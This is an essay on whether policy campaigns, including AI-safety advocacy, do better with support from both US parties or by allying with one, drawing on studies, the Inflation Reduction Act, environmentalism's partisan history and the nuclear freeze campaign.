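These studies may all overstate how much support from both parties helps a campaign. A proposal that upsets nobody will attract both parties and pass, but it might have passed just as easily with one party's sponsors. Legislators and lobbyists also like to join a bill that is already moving, so broad support can be a result of the bill's progress. And a campaign that wins over the second party by giving up half of what it asked for will be counted as a success.

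This problem affects the count of major laws most, because the count leaves out bipartisan bills that died. The Kids Online Safety Act, for example, passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024 but never got a vote on the House floor. Curry and Lee's list of goals is better evidence because it includes the failures.

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues address more of the problem. They use the share, rather than the number, of cosponsors from the other party, because bills gain cosponsors of every kind as they advance. They also compare each legislator with the same person in other years (fixed effects), because otherwise the results might show only that skilful or likeable members attract both allies and success. The findings held when they left out commemorative bills and when they counted only major laws. But fixed effects cannot rule out that a legislator had an easier set of bills in one Congress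 than in the next.

Lorenz accounts for how many groups lobbied on each bill and how evenly they split, because hard-fought issues tend to produce varied coalitions. He still has to assume that a bill does not attract a wider range of supporters just because it is advancing.

An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher decides who backs the proposal. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes one with congressional staff in Washington that simulated lobbying on health policy and varied whether the coalition behind it was credible. Such an experiment can show what staff pay attention to, but not what Congress would pass. A stronger test for real laws would follow the same text through several legislatures, or several Congresses, as its sponsors changed. None of the studies above does this. They also miss influence outside legislation, such as any pressure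 that the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s put on arms talks.

Support from a second party probably helps, by an uncertain but modest amount in most years. It is clearly necessary for an ordinary bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate. Whether it is worth the concessions depends on what a campaign could get from one party alone.

### The case for choosing one party

The political scientist Daniel Schlozman argues in his 2015 book *When Movements Anchor Parties* that movements have gained lasting power by joining a party and becoming a group it depends on. His two successful examples are organised labour, which allied with the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian right, which allied with the Republicans from the late 1970s. Each brought its party voters, money and networks of organisers, and in return had influence over the party's programme for decades, even when its cause was unpopular.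 The Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War never gained a lasting place in a party.

A group with this standing doesn't have to win over the public again for every bill, because its party's politicians are already committed to its cause. The alliance can also bring results outside Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion with the votes of five justices appointed by Republican presidents.

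Few single-issue groups could meet a party's terms for an alliance. Parties want allies who bring millions of votes, and they expect those allies to moderate their demands and drop their radicals. Unions had members in every industrial city and the Christian right had churches, but a research nonprofit worried about engineered viruses has neither. Even labour couldn't get everything it wanted. In 1949, a Democratic Congress failed to repeal the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which had weakened the unions.

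### The Inflation Reduction Act

Climate is the best recent test of addressing a technology risk with one party's support, because it was already a party issue when Democrats won narrow control of Congress and the White House in 2020. They used budget reconciliation to get the Inflation Reduction Act past the filibuster. It passed in August 2022 without a Republican vote in either chamber, by 51 to 50 in the Senate, where Vice-President Kamala Harris broke the tie, and by 220 to 207 in the House. Estimates at the time put its energy and climate spending at about $370 billion over ten years, mostly as tax credits for clean power, electric cars and the factories that make the equipment. The act also let Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, negotiate some drug prices.

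No bipartisan climate effort had come close to this. But with 50 senators and no Republican votes, the bill's supporters needed every Democrat, so they still had to bargain. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, killed a larger version in December 2021 and agreed to the final one only after winning concessions that included new sales of oil and gas leases.

Republicans took control of Congress and the presidency in January 2025, and by July they had used reconciliation to pass their own tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The votes were 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House, with no Democrats in favour.

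| In the 2022 law | What Congress did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Credit of up to $7,500 for buying an electric car | Ended it after September 2025 |
| Credits for home insulation, heat pumps and rooftop solar | Ended them after December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar farms | Limited them to projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Kept them into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
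| Credit for capturing carbon dioxide | Kept it, and raised it for companies that use the gas to extract oil |
| Fee on methane from oil and gas operations | Postponed it to 2034 |
| Medicare drug-price negotiation | Kept it, with more exemptions |

The energy provisions that survived were mostly ones Republicans already liked. The law still gave its supporters nearly three years of subsidies, and cutting the credits does not remove the solar farms and battery factories that companies finished in that time. But until January 2029, any bill to restore the lost credits will have to get past Trump's veto.

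### Keeping a law

Research on older laws doesn't clearly favour either route. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amends laws sooner when diverse political coalitions wrote them than when strong, unified ones did. Coalitions counted as diverse if the parties shared control of the government or if the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. A unified coalition can write a law so that opponents find it harder to change. The report of a project that extended this work, reproduced on Grantome, confirms that laws last longer when one party runs the government, but also finds that they last longer when they were less divisive to begin with. One party ran the government when the Inflation Reduction Act passed, but the act was divisive.

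Whether a law is repealed depends heavily on who wins later elections. A study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, summarised in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), found that repeal became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed the law. Jordan Ragusa, one of the study's two researchers, later wrote that repeal is difficult because it gives legislators less to trade than writing a law does, and because the people who benefit from the law fight to keep it. According to Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, the risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years.

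Before Congress acted in 2025, Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving. Companies stood to lose billions, many of the subsidies went to Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had signed a letter in 2024 asking the Speaker not to repeal the energy credits prematurely. Andrew Garbarino, co-chair of the Climate Solutions Caucus, organised the letter but voted for the 2025 law that cut back the credits, as did all but two House Republicans. Local benefits may have helped to save some credits, but the party's members would not vote down the president's main bill to protect the rest.

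Ragusa made the same forecast for the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, this time correctly. The act passed the Senate in 2022 by 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. Trump called it a disaster during the 2024 campaign, yet the 2025 law raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The comparison suggests that early Republican votes protect a law but doesn't prove it, because Republicans who wanted to compete with China had other reasons to support chip factories in both years.

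Other cases suggest the opposite. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a Republican vote and survived a determined repeal attempt in 2017, by which time millions of people relied on it. The 2025 law made deep cuts to Medicaid, the health programme that the act had expanded. By contrast, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 passed the House by 328 to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11. Congress repealed it a year later, after better-off pensioners objected to paying a surtax for it, according to Econlib's *The 1989 repeal of an entitlement*.

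How easily Congress can repeal a law also depends on its type. A simple Senate majority can undo tax credits and spending through reconciliation, however many votes they passed with. Reconciliation can rarely touch the licensing rules and bans that most technology-risk campaigns want, so opponents would normally need 60 senators to repeal those. These campaigns therefore need the second party more to pass a law, but Congress is less likely to repeal it afterwards.

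Support from both parties gives a law less protection from the president, who runs the agencies that enforce it. In February 2025 the Trump administration froze money for electric-car chargers under the 2021 infrastructure law, which 19 Republican senators had voted for. States sued, and in June a judge ordered the government to release the funds to most of them.

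## What pulls a campaign toward one party?

A president who dislikes a law can hold back its money, as Trump did with the electric-car chargers. Open support from the White House can also hurt a proposal, because it tends to push the other party away.

### When the president takes a side

In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee explains why a president's support can turn the other party against a proposal. Voters see the president as the leader of a party, so a success for the president helps that party's members of Congress. Members of the other party get little credit for helping and may be hurt by it at the next election. That gives them a reason to vote no on a proposal they might otherwise accept.

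Lee tested the idea on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. There were about 8,600 of them, according to the journalist Ezra Klein, who described her data in the New Yorker in 2012. Nearly 4,000 concerned matters with no obvious left or right side, such as whether to send astronauts to Mars. About a third of those votes split the parties when the president had taken no stand, compared with more than half when the president had taken one. Taxes and other familiar disputes usually divided the parties anyway, and a president's involvement divided them further.

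Presidents may be drawn to issues that are already becoming more contentious, so their involvement might not explain the whole gap. Still, most technology risks start out with no obvious partisan side, and a president's stand can do the most damage on such issues. The pattern is also an average, and there are exceptions. Trump backed the First Step Act in 2018, but every Senate Democrat voted for it because Democrats had wanted much of it for years, and it passed the Senate 87 to 12. A president's support probably harms a campaign least when the other party already wants the policy.

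### Party cues

Voters take sides in a similar way. For *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and told them they were taking part in a memory study. Each read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Half read about a plan more generous than any in the country, which gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus housing subsidies, day care and college tuition. The rest read about a plan harsher than any in the country, which gave $250 a month with a lifetime limit of eighteen months.

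Cohen also varied which party supported the plan. In one version of the report, 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives backed it. The other version reversed the figures. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Students | Average rating when Democrats backed the plan | Average rating when Republicans backed the plan |
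|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 2.69 | 5.49 |

Liberals supported the harsh plan if their party did, and conservatives supported the lavish one if theirs did. Once students knew the parties' positions, the contents of the plan did not affect which side they took. The students didn't notice their party's influence. When asked what had shaped their opinions, they gave the most weight to the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government, and the least to what a typical Democrat or Republican believes.

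Cohen thinks a party cue changes what people take a policy to be. A Republican sees a job-training scheme as teaching useful skills if other Republicans support it, but as a handout if Democrats do. He expects the effect to be weaker on issues like abortion, where everybody already knows what the issue stands for. By contrast, few people have a settled view of new technologies such as gene editing or of policies such as AI licensing, so the first clear signal from party leaders can decide what the issue means to their supporters.

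One result that Cohen had not predicted is more encouraging for campaigns. Both groups of students liked a plan better when it went against its backers' reputation. When Republicans backed the plans, the generous one averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. When Democrats backed them, the harsh plan did better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A campaign for new regulation may therefore gain more from a Republican sponsor than from another Democrat, for much the same reason that Colson was so useful on prisons.

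Cohen's experiment was small and used students chosen for their firm party loyalties, and real bills rarely come with a split as clean as 95% to 10%. But there is similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences moved toward what their own party had done. Better information may help a little. In an experiment described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues, but urging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had plenty of information and ignored it, so a good fact sheet is unlikely to undo a cue from a party leader.

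### Donors, allies and labels

People also infer which side a campaign is on from who pays for it. Leicht wrote in September 2025 that senior Trump administration officials were watching where AI safety money came from and dismissing much of the advice they could link to its main donors. White House officials have also attacked AI safety groups in public. The left does not necessarily trust the same donors. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". These are insiders' impressions, and it is unclear how many votes campaigns lose because of a donor's reputation.

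Hiring can also pull a campaign toward one party. People who have worked for a party know its legislators and aides and which arguments appeal to them. A group that hires mostly from one party will find it easier to get meetings there, and after a few years most of its allies in Congress may be from that party, even if nobody planned this.

Politicians who campaign alongside the other party can be attacked for it within their own. In 2008 Newt Gingrich appeared with Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. A group founded by Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, produced the advertisement. When Gingrich ran for the Republican presidential nomination three years later, his rivals used it against him, and he called making it "the dumbest single thing" he had done in recent years. Yet he stayed in the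 campaign for prison reform, where his partners were conservatives he already knew.

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's 2010 primary runoff with less than 30% of the vote. The tax was not the only reason, since he had also voted for the unpopular bank bailout. Discomfort with unlikely partners came before Gun Owners of America left the campaign for open internet rules and before some signatories withdrew from a left–right statement on cloning.

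Sometimes the policy a campaign proposes pulls it toward one party. Most Republicans will see a new tax or a new federal agency as a Democratic idea, whatever danger it is meant to reduce. A campaign can try to design its proposal to avoid this. In 1990, for instance, Congress let power stations buy and sell permits to emit sulphur dioxide, an approach that appealed to Republicans who preferred markets to direct regulation. Both major-party presidential candidates in 2008 supported a similar system for carbon dioxide, known as cap and trade.

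Opponents then began calling cap and trade "cap and tax", which recast a market mechanism as something Republicans had campaigned against for decades. When the House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, by 219 to 212, only eight Republicans voted for it, and the bill never reached a vote in the Senate. The label wasn't the only cause, since a new Democratic president had adopted the policy by then and the country was in a deep recession. But borrowing a design from one party evidently doesn't protect a bill once that party's leaders have turned against it.

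Elections also pull campaigns toward one party. Frances Lee argues in her 2016 book *Insecure Majorities* that when both parties always have a chance of controlling Congress, neither wants to hand the other an achievement. She told Maryland Today that members deal with what they must and otherwise "kick the can down the road", hoping for a stronger position in two years. Recent votes fit her account. Lesniewski and Kelly calculated in *Vote studies* that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of recorded votes in Congress in 2025, above the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. Democrats' new majorities are wider, but both parties still have a presidential election to win in 2028.

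Entering elections can also pull a campaign toward one party. A group that endorses candidates will mostly choose people who already agree with it, and if most of those people belong to one party, most of its money will go there too. The other party's candidates then have less to gain by agreeing with the group in the next election.

### How the environment became a party issue

All these forces affected the American environmental movement, which once had strong support from both parties. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush, a Republican who had campaigned as an environmentalist, asked a Democratic Congress to greatly strengthen the Clean Air Act. The final bill dealt with acid rain, city smog and toxic chemicals, and passed in 1990 by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. Bush signed it that November. In 1992, running for re-election against Bill Clinton and Al Gore, he mocked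 Gore as "Ozone Man".

Clinton won, and in 1993 he proposed a tax on energy based on its heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It was meant partly to protect the environment and partly to reduce the budget deficit. Manufacturers and energy companies campaigned hard against it and won exemptions for some industries. The House passed a budget containing the tax by 219 to 213, with no Republican votes in favour and 38 Democrats against. Democrats from energy-producing states would not accept the tax in the Senate, which replaced it with a small increase in the petrol tax. House Democrats had taken a political risk for a tax that never became law. In November 1994 they lost 54 seats and control of the House, though Clinton's failed health plan and much else also hurt them.

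The next fight was over the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, while governments were still negotiating it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Its lead sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The protocol, agreed in December, required emissions cuts only from rich countries. Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it.

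Congress split by party over the energy tax in 1993 but united against Kyoto in 1997, when trade unions as well as oil companies opposed the treaty. By the time Kyoto was over, however, climate change was closely associated with Gore, who had flown to Japan to rescue the talks, and Republicans could oppose him without political risk.

Industry was also trying to influence public opinion. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal and car companies, helped run an advertising campaign of about $13 million against the Kyoto treaty in 1997. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute's working group drafted a plan whose criteria for victory included ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Conservative think tanks supplied much of the argument. In a 2003 study of Kyoto's defeat, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found 224 documents on global warming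 that 14 of these think tanks had produced between 1990 and 1997. Dunlap and two other colleagues later examined 141 books sceptical of environmental problems and found that more than nine in ten had authors or publishers with links to conservative think tanks.

The longest record of an issue moving toward one party comes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that has scored members of Congress since the early 1970s. A score is the percentage of votes, chosen by the league, on which a member took its side. In the early 1970s the average Democrat scored roughly 20 points above the average Republican, and many Republicans scored higher than many Democrats. In recent years the typical Democrat has scored above 90 and the typical Republican below 20. The league has reason to choose divisive votes because it is looking for differences between candidates, so the scores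 probably exaggerate the gap, but the choice of votes alone does not explain a change that large.

### Could environmentalists have prevented it?

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how environmentalism became partisan for lessons that other movements might use, thinks environmentalists could have done more to win Republican support. In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (AI Impacts, 2024), he argues that environmentalists and climate scientists sought out Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s, above all Gore, and neglected rising Republicans when some would have listened. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his longer report, he adds that this neglect and several badly designed bills gave fossil-fuel companies a chance to ally with Republicans. The energy tax, for example, taxed energy in general rather than greenhouse gases. Heninger considers the companies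 and think tanks more to blame than the environmentalists, but he concentrates on what activists could control.

Heninger also thinks that later choices made matters worse. By his count, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate science in 1995, so environmentalists might still have found allies at the others. Gore could have made his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* with a prominent Republican such as John McCain. Environmental groups took up liberal positions on unrelated subjects and endorsed one party's candidates. They also shifted their attention from local pollution, where people of different parties often agree, to a global problem on which people take cues from national leaders. In his view, the movement gained nothing from partisanship, which did not make it more popular, made laws harder to pass and left policy to change with each new president.

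The political scientist David Karol puts much more weight on the parties themselves. In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), he describes a party as a coalition of organised groups whose politicians take positions that keep those groups satisfied. Environmental groups became part of the Democratic coalition, while the businesses that pay most for environmental rules, including oil, mining and timber companies, had closer ties to Republicans. McCright and Dunlap similarly stress the conservative movement, which needed a new opponent after the Cold War and treated environmental regulation as a threat to free markets. On either view, a few more meetings with Republicans would have changed little, because those who attended would still have had to answer to the same donors and voters.

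The timing gives Karol some support. Democrats already outscored Republicans on the league's ratings in the 1970s, and the Reagan administration tried to weaken environmental rules in 1981, well before the events Heninger emphasises. Environmentalists did look for Republican partners later. McCain sponsored a climate bill with Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, and in 2003 it won 43 votes in the Senate, six of them Republican. Gore's group tried something close to Heninger's suggestion with the Gingrich advertisement, which Gingrich eventually disowned. But these efforts came after the parties had moved apart, and Heninger's main claim is about the years before.

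Heninger's best evidence is that environmental protection has stayed less partisan than in the United States in several European and East Asian democracies whose conservative parties also have ties to business. In the discussion of *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, a reader objected that history cannot prove what would have happened otherwise. Heninger replied that comparisons between countries are not counterfactuals but help in judging them.

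The answer depends on which countries are compared, however. Britain and Japan have much smaller oil and coal industries than the United States. Australia, a leading coal exporter, has had a climate dispute almost as bitter as the American one, and its conservative government repealed a carbon price in 2014, two years after a Labor government introduced it. These cases favour an explanation based on industry. But Norway depends heavily on oil and gas, and nearly all its parties agreed on a common climate policy in 2008. Its many parties usually govern in coalitions, so one that refuses to compromise can be left out of office, whereas in the United States a party can win by refusing.

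Heninger is probably right that the split could have come later or gone less far, but he has not shown that environmentalists alone could have stopped it. His advice may be more useful to a campaign whose opponents have not yet allied with a party. Once a party protects an industry, a campaign has to pull politicians away from an existing ally, which is harder than reaching them first.

### Does attention itself divide people?

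Some campaigners draw another lesson from climate change: stay out of the news. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the standard account of what happens when an issue gets into the news in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Most of the time, a small circle of officials, committee members and interest groups who share a favourable view of the subject controls policy on it. Outsiders pay no attention, and rules change slowly. Critics who lose inside the circle can promote a different view and take their complaint to courts, states or other committees. If enough new people get involved, the circle loses control and policy can change very fast.

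Baumgartner and Jones's main example is nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, a single congressional committee and the industry controlled it, and magazines covered it enthusiastically. They coded the tone of those articles year by year and found that it turned critical before this joint control collapsed. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years.

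This theory is about how policy changes, and party conflict is only one possible result when an issue spreads beyond experts. In 1970, for example, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and public attention to a technology's harms has rarely been higher. Yet both parties supported a far-reaching Clean Air Act that year, which passed the Senate 73 to 0 and the House 374 to 1.

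The Kyoto debate, by contrast, divided partisans. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the publicity of autumn 1997. Overall opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats shifted toward the Clinton administration's view and strong Republicans away from it. Leaders of both parties had competed to look greener in 1970, but in 1997 they disagreed in public, and the extra attention exposed people who had not thought about the subject before to that disagreement. A campaign that becomes famous therefore risks dividing the public by party if party leaders disagree about its issue.

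Staying quiet also has drawbacks. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public cares little about an issue, the people with money and access decide it, which in AI means the companies. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation polled about 10,000 people in five countries and found AI well down their list of worries, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has since become much harder to keep out of public debate, whatever campaigners prefer. The interviewer in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026) remarked that public interest felt very different from six months earlier.

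Leicht, who was the guest on that programme, still opposes building a mass movement about AI safety. One of his objections is that useful rules on advanced AI keep changing with the technology. He gives the example of limits on any system trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, a threshold that goes out of date. Experts can revise their demands, but people who joined a movement for one demand tend to see revision as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can show that deaths are falling and move on to the next measure. There is no similar figure to track for the risk of human extinction, so a movement can more easily drift from its purpose as more popular complaints about jobs or big companies take over.

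Leicht fears that a badly run campaign would spoil existing public support, and he points to a 2025 vote in which 99 senators agreed to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He credits the result to opposition that politicians believed was spontaneous, channelled by figures such as Steve Bannon. If donors had visibly built that opposition, he thinks, supporters of the ban would have dismissed the phone calls as paid for. He also expects the public to judge careful experts by the movement's most extreme members, particularly if the same foundations fund both. He would prefer small organisations that speak for a specific group on a specific issue, as the youth group Encode has done on child sexual abuse material.

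In a later essay, *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht questions whether attention to AI would produce the debate campaigners want. Many campaigners imagine voters weighing AI policy alongside the cost of living, and count it as a victory when Bernie Sanders talks about AI safety. Leicht expects instead that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". If so, politicians will use AI in their existing quarrels, which are mostly between the parties.

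PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants a treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians often accept the argument about AI risk in private but do nothing because no voters are pressing them to act. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, said that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. Bricmont sits with the Greens, so her remark suggests that sympathetic politicians want public support, but not that a movement could win over unsympathetic ones.

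Da Rui and Fournes rely on the group's structure to guard against drift. National chapters run their own activities but must follow a common charter, and the central office can take away a chapter's right to use the name. The group chooses language and partners that are acceptable across the political mainstream, refuses alliances with groups it expects to encourage violence, and avoids general hostility to technology. It makes one demand, because a movement cannot rally behind a list of hedged options. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better measure if one appeared, but it is doubtful that thousands of volunteers recruited for a pause would follow them, as Leicht argued.

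One volunteer's experience also suggests that Leicht's worry is realistic. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. He wrote that local leaders try to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction. Another commenter passed on a concern from a group chat that highly competent political operators would take over whatever support such campaigns gathered, but did not think this was a good enough reason to stop campaigning. PauseAI's organisers replied that a trained membership with a precise demand is harder to capture than a crowd.

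PauseAI US, which has separate leadership, welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposals. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". But the two organisations share a name, and a politician who objects to one's actions is unlikely to check which of them was responsible.

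Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that researches protest, is more optimistic about mass movements. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), the lab argues that movements grow when people share a grievance and have leaders, resources, a political opportunity and an event that makes the danger feel real. It wants organisers to connect striking screenwriters and victims of faulty facial recognition with scientists who fear superhuman AI. Cathy Rogers, one of its researchers, considers polarisation a reasonable worry but thinks experts underestimate what the public can understand.

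The lab's research on the road-blocking group Insulate Britain found that people disliked the protests but talked far more about home insulation, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht responds that radicals help moderates only when the public can tell them apart. That may be hard in AI, where radicals and moderates often share donors and friends.

Several of the lab's favourite examples also come from Britain, where the main parties agreed on climate targets at the time. Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion therefore did not have to overcome a party that rejected the goal when they pushed Parliament to declare a climate emergency in 2019. In the United States, the parties were already divided on climate when the same protests took place. A movement there might still bring Democrats to act faster, but the British examples offer little evidence about whether it could recruit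 Republicans.

The lab's own data complicates the case for a movement specifically about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, in which extinction was the harm that least moved people to act, scoring 14 out of 100. PauseAI's largest protest, held in London the month before, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre planned near a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developers gave up. So far, the groups that can frighten politicians have been those with local complaints, and neither party's leaders tell people which side to take in a data centre dispute in a Republican county.

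## Why did the nuclear freeze end up with one party when the test ban did not?

The campaign for a nuclear freeze also won its first votes in small towns, before party leaders had told anyone which side to take. Within three years about 70% of Americans supported it. But by 1984 it was a Democratic cause, and Ronald Reagan, the Republican president whose weapons programme it had tried to stop, won re-election in 49 states. By contrast, an earlier campaign against nuclear weapons tests helped to win a treaty in 1963 that most senators in both parties approved.

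### A proposal for Middle America

In the late 1970s Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, was giving talks to American peace groups and thought they needed an achievable common goal. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she suggested two aims in mid-1979, a halt to new nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second.

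The peace groups already wanted a unilateral moratorium, which would have bound the United States whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that if both countries had to stop, "the great majority of the American people" would agree. In April 1980 her institute and three religious peace organisations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Forsberg argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a mutual halt would leave neither side behind and would make deep cuts possible later. A mutual freeze also answered the common charge that peace activists wanted America to disarm alone.

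Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics.

In 1979 Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, proposed a freeze amendment to the arms treaty SALT II. The proposal interested Randall Kehler, a local activist who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft. Kehler and other volunteers collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns there voted for it. Reagan carried 33 communities in the area on the same day, and 30 of those also backed the freeze, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on the Reagan White House's files.

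The campaign then tried hard to look mainstream. Its organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up headquarters in St. Louis. Kehler, whom Wittner describes as clean-cut and keen on consensus, became national coordinator. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils and one or both chambers of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. So had the American Nurses Association, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of trade unions, which had been fairly hawkish for most of the Cold War.

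The freeze campaign had nobody like Charles Colson, the prison reformer whom conservatives trusted because he agreed with them on nearly everything else. Its founders came from the peace movement. Hatfield, its best-known Republican, had tried to end the Vietnam War by cutting off its funding, so he had little standing with the hawks in his party. The campaign was also weaker in the South, where many Democrats were hawks too.

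### Two resolutions with the same word in them

In March 1982 Hatfield and Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, announced a resolution for an immediate freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), compares it with a rival resolution from Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican. The Jackson-Warner resolution, which Reagan endorsed, called for a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to "equal and sharply reduced levels".

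Supporters of the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution thought the superpowers were about even militarily, while supporters of the Jackson-Warner resolution thought the Soviet Union was ahead in ways that a freeze would make permanent. Soviet land-based missiles were newer and could carry heavier loads, and some strategists feared that a surprise attack could destroy American land-based missiles in their silos. Critics answered that the United States could still strike back with its submarines and bombers, and that it had more warheads in total.

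An immediate freeze would also have stopped at least three of the five parts of Reagan's plan to modernise American nuclear forces, including a new bomber and a new land-based missile. He could hardly accept it without abandoning his defence policy, whereas the Jackson–Warner resolution let him build the weapons while he negotiated.

The rival resolution also let members of Congress vote for a freeze while siding with the president. In a memo that Maar found, James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that without "freeze language" the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement. Both resolutions had a sponsor from each party, so bipartisan sponsorship did not distinguish them.

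The Democratic-controlled House of Representatives voted first. In June 1982, seven Republicans on its Foreign Affairs Committee supported a freeze resolution, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. Eleven days earlier, nearly a million people had marched and rallied for a freeze in New York. The White House paid little attention to the House until the last days, then called or wrote to almost every wavering member, according to the Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*.

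On 5 August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the committee's text with one that Reagan backed. About fifty Democrats voted for the replacement, and fewer than thirty Republicans voted against it. One Texas congressman told a newspaper that in his region only a vote to raise taxes would hurt him more than a vote for an immediate freeze.

That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the cities and counties. In California, where Reagan campaigned against it, it passed with about 52% of the vote. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% favoured the freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982.

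Support for the freeze, however, did not always translate into votes for candidates who backed it. The Christian Science Monitor had picked a New York race as the clearest test of the freeze's electoral power, because it was the one plain difference between two sitting congressmen whom redistricting had forced to run against each other. Peter Peyser, the Democrat who supported the freeze, lost to Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who had voted with Reagan.

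### Bishops and evangelicals

Churches gave the campaign its best chance of reaching conservatives. Evangelical Christians had become important to Reagan's coalition, and their leaders disagreed about the freeze. Jerry Falwell, leader of the conservative group Moral Majority, took out newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers". He said that defeating the freeze mattered more than abortion or school prayer. Billy Graham, the most famous evangelist in the country and a friend of Reagan's, spoke in favour of the freeze. In a Gallup poll that Maar cites, evangelicals favoured it by more than three to one.

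Graham damaged his standing in 1982, when he went to a disarmament conference in Moscow and preached obedience to authority. Prominent evangelicals concluded that the Soviet government had used him. In March 1983 Reagan argued against the freeze in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals, in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He said he would accept a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires".

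The Catholic bishops worried the White House more. Catholics had usually voted Democratic, but Reagan had won them by a single point in 1980 and needed them again. On 3 May 1983 the bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter that asked for a halt to new nuclear weapons. They had rejected the administration's request for the weaker word "curb", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The letter also condemned abortion and urged peace activists who disagreed to think again, which made the bishops hard to dismiss as liberals.

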